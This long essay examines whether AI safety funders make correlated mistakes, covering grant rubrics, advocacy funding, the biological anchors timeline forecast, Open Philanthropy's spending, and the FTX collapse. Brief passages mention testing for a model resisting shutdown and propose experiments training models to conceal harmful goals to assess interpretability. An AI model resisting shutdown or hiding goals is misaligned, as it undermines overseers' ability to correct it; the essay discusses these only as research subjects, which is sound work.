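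The other complaint is that funders don't use scoring rubrics, which list the criteria for judging an application and how many points each is worth. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where rubrics were normal. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that couldn't be counted. The series describes rejections from AI safety funders that included no scores and often no reasons.

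Some funders had more formal practices than this suggests. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from -5 to +5, but without separate criteria. One of its managers defended the lack of common criteria by saying that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that advocates would schedule hundreds of useless meetings with Congress if points depended on the number of meetings. The series replies that a rubric could also score the quality of meetings, and that grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why.

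A published rubric would help outsiders find a funder's mistakes, because they could see which criteria the funder had weighted too heavily. But it wouldn't necessarily make different funders' mistakes less correlated. If five funders adopted one rubric that undervalued advocacy, they would all undervalue it, whereas their informal judgments might have differed. Funders could make their mistakes easier to find and less correlated if each published its own criteria and had its evaluators score applications before discussing them.

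### Other reasons to say no

Open Philanthropy did give the Center some reasons. It praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and said the group's lobbying record was better than expected but still not strong enough. It also applied an especially high bar to groups with the Center's tax status, which lets them lobby freely but means donors can't deduct their gifts. Many foundations can't support such groups at all, so funding for them is scarce.

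Advocacy can also do lasting harm, by provoking the partisan backlash that some funders fear or by helping to pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. Wasted research costs money but seldom prevents later research, so a funder could reasonably demand stronger evidence from advocates than from researchers. It could also accept that many policy ideas will never reach Congress, since some will look impractical or harmful on close examination.

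The former employee who counted the fellowships thought the Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members had left early, partly because staff disagreed about strategy. After talking to people familiar with the funders, the employee put more of the blame on the Center's own mistakes, but still thought funders had held advocacy to too high a standard. Commenters suggested other explanations, including grantmakers' ties to AI companies and press coverage that linked advocacy groups to their donors.

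The funders did support some advocacy. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $3m for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies Congress. The former employee guessed that about 2.5% of all AI safety money, or $20m a year, went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. That percentage can't be compared directly with the ratio of three researchers to one advocate, because the total includes money for technical research, while the ratio covers only governance.

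We can't tell from one rejected organisation whether funders were biased against advocacy. To find out, we would want to compare how they treated advocates and researchers with similarly strong records and equally well-run organisations. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, having written the first essay as an appeal for donations.

### The project that never happened

An approach that gets no money produces no results to compare with those of funded approaches. Suppose a funder supports 20 research projects and four of them influence policy. It supports no advocacy projects because it thinks they are a waste of money, but each would have had a 35% chance of influencing policy, so 20 of them would have produced about seven successes. Four successes may look respectable, and the funder can't discover its mistake from the research projects alone.

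Even a modest trial could help. If research projects succeed 20% of the time and advocacy projects 35% of the time, advocacy would come out ahead in about four out of five trials with twenty projects of each kind. The funder would need to decide in advance what counts as success, because counting published papers would favour researchers and counting meetings would favour advocates.

Judging whether a grant worked is harder in AI governance than in most areas of philanthropy. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count malaria cases, but there is no way to count the AI disasters that a law prevented. Funders can still track intermediate results, such as amendments that a congressional office accepted, and ask outside experts which of them mattered. Without checks like these, a funder mostly learns from experience how to choose among projects of the kind it already likes.

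### Malaria and the Gates Foundation

Global health has had a similar argument about a much larger funder. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who led the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained in a memo to its director-general that money from the Gates Foundation was narrowing scientific debate. The New York Times made the memo public in February 2008. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members' funding was linked, which gave them an interest in protecting one another's work and made it harder for the WHO to get independent reviews.

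Kochi's main example was giving infants an older malaria drug at their routine vaccination visits, whether or not they were ill. Early trials had found a moderate benefit. WHO staff had doubts because each dose protected a child only briefly and the parasite was becoming resistant to the drug. According to Kochi, the Gates Foundation and scientists it funded responded with intense and aggressive opposition.

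Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, rejected the charge. He said that the foundation didn't hold the scientists it supported captive and that it encouraged external review. The foundation had asked the US Institute of Medicine to assess the treatment, and in 2008 the institute's committee concluded that the treatment deserved further investment.

Later evidence partly supported both sides. In 2009 John Aponte and colleagues pooled six trials in The Lancet and found that the treatment reduced malaria cases by about 30% in the first year of life. The WHO recommended it in 2010 for areas with substantial malaria and limited drug resistance. But a 2019 Cochrane review found that the drug's benefit seemed to have faded, with little or no effect in trials conducted after 2009. Very few countries adopted the treatment in the decade after the WHO recommended it, so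 the foundation's support hadn't been enough to make it standard practice.

These results are direct evidence about the treatment, but only indirect evidence about Kochi's broader complaint. The foundation could have backed a useful treatment and still made its critics harder to hear. Critics of its influence might also point out that it paid for the pooled analysis and the institute's review. But the trials counted sick children, so a sceptic could check the central claim without trusting the foundation's judgment. Such a check is seldom possible for AI safety's largest strategic questions.

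### How strong is the causal evidence?

The evidence is strongest for applicants adapting their plans, because the main funder has seen them do it. We also have direct evidence that some donors and evaluators defer to others, though we don't know how often this changes a decision. The evidence that grantmakers' backgrounds or their training programmes distort funding is weaker. It consists mostly of patterns we would also see if funders had good reasons to prefer research and hired and trained people accordingly.

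Better evidence could come from applications that only just succeeded or failed. The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold for approving a grant was once an average score of 2.9. Applicants who scored 2.8 and 3.0 were probably very similar, so a researcher could compare what they worked on and believed three years later. If those just above the threshold had moved closer to the fund's views than those just below it, the grant would be a likely cause. The researcher could also check whether other funders later favoured the applicants who got grants. A large difference would suggest that those funders were copying the fund's decisions, although a first grant also gives people time to do work that deserves a second.

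Staffing changes at a large funder offer another way to test whether smaller funders follow it, because they can alter its spending even when the quality of applications stays the same. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical safety grants, though the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If smaller funders also cut back on technical work during the shortage and resumed it once Open Philanthropy hired more people, they were probably following its lead. If they spent more during the shortage, they were filling the gap.

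## Which judgments has the field had to revise together?

Between 2020 and 2026, some of AI safety's best-known forecasters moved their estimated dates for very capable AI at least ten years earlier. The field's largest funder concluded that it had been too slow to fund technical research. Google DeepMind scaled back its work on part of a research programme that had attracted a rush of newcomers.

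Any of these revisions might reveal a correlated error, but a change of mind isn't enough to establish one. We also need to know how many people held the earlier view, whether they got it from the same source, and whether it was a mistake or a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. If someone with separate funding acted on a different view, we can see how much that protected the field.

### How the biological anchors forecast worked

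According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy when it asked for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean software that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times its present rate, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

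The report treated computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and how much a developer could afford in each future year. Transformative AI would probably become possible once developers could afford the computation required.

Cotra estimated the requirement using comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. The most important ones started from the human brain. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra assumed that the model would have to be about ten times the size of a human brain. The estimate also depended on the length of the tasks the model had to learn, because a million attempts at an hour-long task use far more computation than a million attempts at a one-second task. In 2021, training such a model on tasks that needed days or months of thought would have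 cost around a million trillion dollars. A more demanding anchor used all the computation animals had performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

The effective computation available to developers would grow each year because computing would get cheaper, companies would spend more on it, and better algorithms would get more out of the same amount. Multiplying these three growth rates gives the overall growth rate. Karnofsky reports the result as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median estimate was about 2050.

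### One bad input

Most of the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors report held up well, according to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* AI kept improving as developers used more computation, and Cotra more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year, or tripled in efficiency annually.

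Cotra based this input mainly on a single study by Hernandez and Brown. The study found that the computation an image classifier needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards TAI would be slower than progress on a narrow task with a clear score, and lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years, an improvement of 32% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains.

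As a simplified calculation, suppose transformative AI requires a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that level takes log(10¹²)/log(g) years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure for algorithms | 3.6 times | 22 |
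| The image study's figure, without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7 times | 18 |
| The later figure for algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Later figures for every input | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's full model gave later dates than this, partly because nobody can increase spending that fast for decades. But correcting the figure for algorithms removes most of the difference between the top and bottom rows. In 2025 John Crox put the later figures into a successor to Cotra's model, and it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

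Everyone who adopted Cotra's median also adopted its mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least thought, but someone who remembered only "2050" wouldn't have known to doubt that estimate.

### How widely people shared the forecast

Cotra's report on AI timelines carried a notice that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, but Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder, said in 2021 that his best guesses were similar. He suspected the method was too conservative. In the 2022 survey on deference, respondents named Cotra more often than any other outside source. Daniel Kokotajlo called the report the best thing written on timelines and thought every discussion of the subject should start with it.

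People using the same source did not always reach the same answer. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs that seemed wrong, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to distrust the method, since people could apparently choose inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

Other people had reached shorter timelines before Cotra wrote anything. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, one participant described a 2017 exercise in which eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. This is good evidence that a date near 2050 was never the whole field's view, although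 colleagues at one institute aren't independent judges.

Some critics noticed the report's weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected to its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and noted only in passing that its forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, expected algorithms to improve faster and thought the model understated the uncertainty by using single numbers instead of ranges for important inputs. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach and expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He seems to have been right that the dates were too late but wrong about the most likely reason, since Astral Codex Ten found no such break with existing methods by early 2026.

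### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved the median forecast for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The odds of TAI by 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, which makes sense if the new evidence and arguments were about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

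The main reason for the revision was that Cotra lowered the threshold for a transformative model. Cotra had assumed that such a model would need to do almost any job a remote worker could do. Automating most AI research now seemed enough, because the resulting systems could soon help to automate everything else. Cotra also found that the report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and saw AI do better on several tests than forecasters had expected. None of the changes simply raised the estimate of algorithmic progress, although a reader of the update pointed to newer data suggesting that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year.

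The revised forecast came partly through the same small circle as the original. The 2020 report grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. In 2022, Cotra thanked Carl Shulman for help with three of the main arguments for shorter timelines, and Christiano and Kokotajlo for help with one each. These people may well have been right, but anyone who then moved their own forecast from 2050 to 2040 because Cotra had done so added no new evidence for 2040.

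Cotra was unusually frank about social pressure on the forecast. A large revision would make the original report look less reasonable, which was a reason to revise too slowly. But most of Cotra's friends already believed in short timelines. Over two years, Cotra had constantly heard that the forecast was too late and almost never that it was too early, which most economists and AI researchers would probably have said.

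### Did the forecast direct the money?

Yudkowsky started the 2025 discussion to test a harsher claim, that the belief that advanced AI was far off had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalled its staff saying that grants to MIRI would depend on the view represented by reports like Cotra's.

Several people who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy disagreed. One accepted that its view in 2020 amounted to a median arrival time about 30 years away, but said this made little difference to technical grants because people prefer to prepare for early arrival, when their work has more influence. This person had worked at a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and remembered Open Philanthropy staff refusing to reveal one of their beliefs in case the centre's researchers adopted it. Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, described spending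 a lot of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained.

These are the memories of people defending their own record or their colleagues', so a document from 2016 is better evidence. In it, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and that this belief was important to how highly Open Philanthropy planned to prioritise AI. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that when a funder thinks disaster is distant and unlikely but pays for some research just in case, the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good.

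Karnofsky also objected to judging decisions by forecasts. In his experience, many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to put less effort into policy and to fund almost anything that could absorb the money. He still thinks both would have been mistakes. If he is right, a more accurate forecast could have led to worse grants.

Outsiders also seem unlikely to have corrected the field. Cotra's report predicted that the largest training runs would cost $1bn in 2025. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* reports that in 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted $35m for 2024 and only $100m for 2030. They had different sources from Open Philanthropy's staff but erred in the same direction and by far more, so averaging their forecasts with Cotra's would have made the result worse.

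Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In 2021 Karnofsky gave TAI an even chance of arriving by 2060, and he now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* reports that, before an update in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. According to Astral Codex Ten, serious opinion on human-level AI ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The input for algorithmic progress has clearly proved wrong, but the date remains untested because TAI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived. One participant in the 2025 discussion still had a median of around 2045 for it.

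### Too little money for technical safety

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50m to technical safety research in 2024 and that this rate of spending was too slow. About $25m of its technical spending that year went to tests of what AI agents can do. If that was part of the $50m, only about $25m was left for everything else, including methods for making models safer.

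Berger's two reasons were that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people and was disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger thinks it was too slow to revise its judgment of technical work, because better AI models now let researchers look for predicted failures, such as a model resisting shutdown, in real systems and test remedies.

Only the disappointment is a judgment that other people could have shared. The hiring problem is different, because an organisation can know what it should fund and still lack the staff to do it. Open Philanthropy had known about this limit for years. Cotra, who later managed the technical grants, wrote in the 2022 update that shorter timelines should in theory shift money towards AI but would change little in practice, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more and lacked people to find and assess grants. Berger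 (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, listed more aggressive hiring for catastrophic risks among the lessons of the previous two years. Similarly, Open Philanthropy recognised early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but for some years nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

Coefficient Giving later acknowledged that one independent fund, AISTOF, had acted sooner. AISTOF opened in September 2023. Schmidt Sciences' profile of its manager, *JueYan Zhang*, reports that the fund had raised more than $10m and paid out more than $7m. Manifund's later *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* gives totals of more than $30m raised and more than 150 grants committed.

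AISTOF could help the projects it chose, but it couldn't make up for Open Philanthropy's delay. It opened too late to help in 2022, and it also funds governance work and evaluations. Open Philanthropy's technical grants rose by more than $100m between 2024 and 2025, over three times the total AISTOF had raised by the time of Manifund's count. A small funder that judges differently can keep some researchers in the field until the main funder changes its mind, and their results may help persuade it.

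The earlier caution may also have been reasonable for a while. Previous grants had disappointed, and Favaloro and colleagues had found few excellent projects to fund. Berger acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well the larger grants would work. The caution is more likely to have been a mistake in 2024 than in 2022, because by 2024 researchers had far more capable models to study. We don't know whether other funders had been disappointed for the same reasons, so this looks like one organisation's error, which mattered because of the organisation's size.

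### The dispute over interpretability

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability hope that studying a model's internal workings will reveal dangerous aims or deception that its answers don't show. By 2024 this research was so popular that academics who already studied language models had begun to adopt the name. In a paper that Transformer quotes, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

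Hendrycks blames this enthusiasm on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, and the leaders' views could certainly have reached the main funder. In 2016, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI, and warned of the risk of relying too heavily on three junior researchers who were also close friends. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Olah became one of the best-known advocates of mechanistic interpretability.

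But access to a funder doesn't prove influence over its grants, and Open Philanthropy's budget is a reason to doubt that influence. If half of its technical money in 2024 went to tests of AI agents, all other technical research, including interpretability, shared the remaining $25m or so. That doesn't look like a funder spending heavily on its advisers' favourite subject, though the money may have mattered more in earlier years, or in training programmes that steered students towards interpretability. Students could also have chosen interpretability because the early results were exciting and the experiments were cheap enough to run without a company's resources.

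DeepMind didn't need a grantmaker's approval to change course, because it pays its own researchers. Its decision shows that an institution with its own money can pull back from a popular programme, though DeepMind pulled back from only some of the work. A company may also drop a project because it has found a better use for the same people. The decision doesn't show that the original investment was foolish, because a programme with a one-in-five chance of exposing hidden deception could be well worth funding even though it would probably fail.

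Experiments could settle more of this dispute than arguments about who influenced whom. Researchers could train some models to conceal a harmful goal and leave others unchanged, then have one team try to identify the altered models by examining their internals, and another by questioning them. If the first team did no better over many trials, the field would have good reason to think it had overinvested in interpretability, whatever its reasons for doing so.

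### The mistakes nobody has found yet

A list of past revisions leaves out the errors that matter most, which are the ones everyone in the field still makes. It also favours mistakes that are easy to measure. Five years of data were enough to reveal the error in Cotra's figure for algorithms. If researchers are wrong about whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems, they may not find out until somebody builds one.

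The list also leaves out shared judgments that proved right. Cotra's assumption that more computation would keep producing better AI was an equally common starting point, and it held. Three revisions out of five shared judgments would be alarming, but three out of fifty would be much less so. Nobody kept a list in advance, so we can't calculate what fraction had to be revised.

Hindsight also makes the mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. If one of a forecast's ten uncertain inputs turns out to be badly wrong, a critic looking back needs to examine only that one, but a reviewer with time to check two at random would have had a 20% chance of choosing it. Cotra's reviewers had a better chance because she noted in her report which input had received the least attention. They would still have needed to know which way to correct it, and Cotra expected readers to disagree about that.

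Today's shorter timelines could be a shared mistake in the opposite direction. One participant in the 2025 discussion expected several prominent forecasts of very powerful AI by 2027 to turn out to be much too early, and thought Cotra would then deserve credit for resisting them.

Even past beliefs can be hard to establish. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, two people close to Open Philanthropy, took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Outsiders would have seen more agreement on long timelines than there was. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone wished that such people would publish a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a text but lets its author prove later what it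 said. If the hosts had done this in 2018, we could now check their forecasts without relying on anyone's memory.

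## What did the collapse of FTX show?

In 2022 AI safety briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all to charity. In late February his foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported work on AI, pandemics and other issues affecting humanity's long-term prospects. FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give at least $100m that year and thought it could give up to $1bn. By mid-November its staff had resigned, FTX was bankrupt, and grantees were waiting for money they never received.

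### What the fund gave and promised

In a June update, FTX Future Fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132m. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20m. These figures cover money the fund had decided to give, some of which may never have been paid out. Forty-one large grants made up $109m of the total. One was $15m to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, so part of another funder's budget also came from Bankman-Fried.

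*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the often-quoted figure of $32m for the fund's AI safety grants from February to August. This isn't a share of the $132m, which covers only the period to June, and it is too high if the fund never paid some of the grants. Even so, it is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in all of 2023.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised over $530m to more than 70 AI organisations. But $500m of that was an investment in Anthropic, and the rest is close to the $32m estimate. Unlike a grant, the investment gave FTX shares that its estate could sell after the bankruptcy. The estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3bn, so nobody needed to ask Anthropic for the $500m back.

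In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk described a conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their resignation letter, they wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

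FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for stealing roughly $8bn from customers, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*.

### Paying the money back

The estate could also try to recover money that grantees had already received. American bankruptcy law offers two main kinds of clawback. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, here from about mid-August 2022, and is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of the others. A fraudulent transfer claim can cover the two years before the filing, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate has to show either that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that it got too little in return while it was already insolvent.

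Nobody knew at first how these rules would apply to grants. Some lawyers thought preference claims were very unlikely to succeed against grantees. But a charity's good work doesn't return any money to the donor's creditors, which makes it hard to argue that FTX got fair value. Some grants had come from a foundation that wasn't bankrupt, but an estate can sometimes pursue money that has passed from one recipient to another. Employees and suppliers whom a grantee had paid for real work were much safer.

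Some grantees returned money on moral grounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25m grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law let ARC keep it. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, minus legal and administrative expenses. It called the decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

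Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was in that position. It had received about $4m and spent nearly all of it before the collapse. Lightcone says it offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

The largest settlement in the effective altruism movement came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports a payment of $26,786,503, equal to everything the charities had received from FTX in 2022. The settlement let their projects raise money again without donors worrying that their donations would go to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

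On 25 October 2023 the estate also asked the court for a subpoena to learn more about at least $6.5m that FTX had sent the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes the estate's complaint that the centre had refused to account for the payments voluntarily. FTX made the payments between May and September 2022, so the 90-day rule could have covered only the later ones. The request for information also did not establish that the estate could recover any of the money.

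Outside institutions had also taken FTX's money. Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* reports that FTX's gifts to Stanford were largely for pandemic research. ProPublica (2022), an investigative news organisation, had received $1.6m of a promised $5m for reporting on pandemics. It ended the grant and agreed to return the money.

According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They started with the largest and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing. By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70m from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and the estate doesn't seem to have extended it. American grantees that hadn't been sued and hadn't agreed to give the estate more time should therefore be safe from new claims.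 For two years, though, grantees couldn't be sure they were free to spend the money they had.

### One funder left to fill the gap

On the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Although none of the money it directed was invested in FTX, it expected many of the fund's grantees to apply to it for money, and it wanted to decide how much to raise its bar for grants. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants during the pause, which lasted until early 2023.

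Open Philanthropy also invited emergency applications from the Future Fund's grantees. People could apply if a promised grant hadn't arrived, or if they had received one and wanted to set it aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy considered the value of stability but otherwise used its normal standards, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. It didn't offer to insure grantees against clawbacks. Berger later wrote that the applications had led Open Philanthropy to strong opportunities, and that it had helped some of the stranded organisations.

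ARC was one organisation that could turn to Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists a two-year Open Philanthropy grant to ARC in November 2022 for $1.25m, the same amount that ARC was setting aside. The entry doesn't link the grant to that money, and Open Philanthropy had already supported ARC in March. Either way, ARC ended the year more dependent on the field's main funder than it had expected.

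Some readers of Open Philanthropy's announcement thought the organization should spend more, since the collapse had taken away the money but not the researchers or their ideas. Others replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was worth saving, and proposed three months of support to help people in weaker projects move on. One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy ask the Future Fund's former team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and plan to fund those. This would have been quick, but it would have passed the Future Fund's judgments on to Open Philanthropy.

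The money people had expected mattered more than the money they had received. Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", as Berger put it, that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropy in this area fell by more than half. It must therefore have expected Bankman-Fried to give more than all other donors combined, including its own.

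Open Philanthropy's usual rule of thumb is that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its funding, so halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find good enough grants, while keeping the higher bar it had set after the collapse. These decisions are consistent because a funder with many more good proposals to choose from can spend more while being more selective.

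Smaller funders couldn't make up the difference. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with earlier expectations. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, was short by about $450,000 a month, partly because of a change in its relationship with Open Philanthropy.

FTX's apparent wealth also influenced grants that it didn't pay for. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a large event venue in Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments made money seem plentiful. Berger says this lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. After the collapse, the grant no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the building. The two funders' decisions were correlated, even though neither gave the other any money, because Open Philanthropy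 had planned around FTX's fortune.

### Two fortunes that fell together

Open Philanthropy was in a poor position to replace another donor, because its assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. Much of the loss came from Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy changed its plans halfway through the year, well before FTX failed. It cut its tentative allocation for global health charities recommended by GiveWell from $500m to $350m.

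Fortunes from a social network and a cryptocurrency exchange can shrink at the same time. In 2022, Meta's share price and the price of bitcoin each fell by nearly two-thirds, as rising interest rates made investors less willing to hold risky assets. Suppose each of two donors has a 20% chance of losing half its fortune in a given year. Both will lose half in the same year 4% of the time if their losses are independent, and 12% of the time if the losses have a correlation of 0.5.

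Falling markets explain only part of what happened in 2022. An honest exchange would have earned less when cryptocurrency prices fell, but it could still have returned its customers' deposits. FTX couldn't because it had taken those deposits. Donors whose wealth came from FTX lost all of it, while Open Philanthropy's assets later recovered about half of their losses.

Open Philanthropy's annual giving didn't fall with its assets either. It recommended more than $650m in 2022, up from about $400m the year before. The forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* (2022) compared the funder's spending with estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and found little relationship. A foundation that spends a small part of its assets each year can spread a loss over many years. Open Philanthropy's losses still affect how it treats a sudden wave of applicants, because each extra grant now uses up a larger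 share of its remaining assets.

People already knew that relying on a few volatile fortunes was dangerous. Moskovitz was gradually selling Meta shares to spread the risk. The Future Fund had put up $100,000 for an essay contest on criticism of effective altruism, and a warning about cryptocurrency billionaires won no prize in what was apparently the same contest. Grantees could do little about how a donor invested, but they could have asked how long they would survive if the donor's assets fell by half.

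### Losing the income and trusting the donor

The collapse combined two failures that could have happened separately and need different remedies. Grantees depended on Bankman-Fried for income, and many people wrongly trusted him. If he had been honest but had lost everything in the market, grantees would still have gone unpaid, although nobody would have misjudged his character. If the fraud had gone undetected for another decade, the misjudgment would have been just as bad, but the money would have kept arriving.

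ARC could return its grant and keep operating because it had unspent money and other supporters. But neither had stopped it from accepting stolen money. More careful checks on donors might have prevented that, but they can't prevent an honest donor from becoming insolvent.

Dividing up the grant decisions did not protect the funding. More than a hundred people had budgets to allocate through the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. They may have judged projects quite independently, but all their budgets came from Bankman-Fried, so the money disappeared on the same day.

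### Warnings that stayed private

Some people in effective altruism had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. In 2018 many of Alameda's early staff left at once. In the comments under the resignation letter, a critic with friends among them listed their complaints, including extreme risks, large losses and a failure to separate investors' money from the company's own. One of the staff who left disputed parts of this account but thought the complaints about risk-taking were the most accurate. Another recalled telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and assumed they had thought it was an exaggeration.

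Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. They feared he would retaliate, so they insisted on confidentiality. Habryka warned colleagues and objected privately when others praised Bankman-Fried's supposedly frugal life, but he said little in public. He thought most of the praise came from organisations in Britain with which he had little contact and sometimes tense relations.

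In 2021, Yudkowsky asked people he considered leaders of the movement whether Bankman-Fried drove hard bargains but kept them, or broke his word. They said, roughly, that Alameda had been through a bad breakup and that those who left felt cheated. Yudkowsky heard nothing about poor financial controls and tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his agreements.

These are recollections from the days after the collapse, when everyone had reason to remember being suspicious. The former staff also disagreed about what had happened, and nobody Habryka spoke to had expected fraud on this scale. But several people independently described private warnings, and some admitted things that reflected badly on themselves. Habryka had accepted FTX's money despite his doubts. He reasoned that this would leave more of other donors' money for better uses, and he expected FTX's money to come with more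 freedom.

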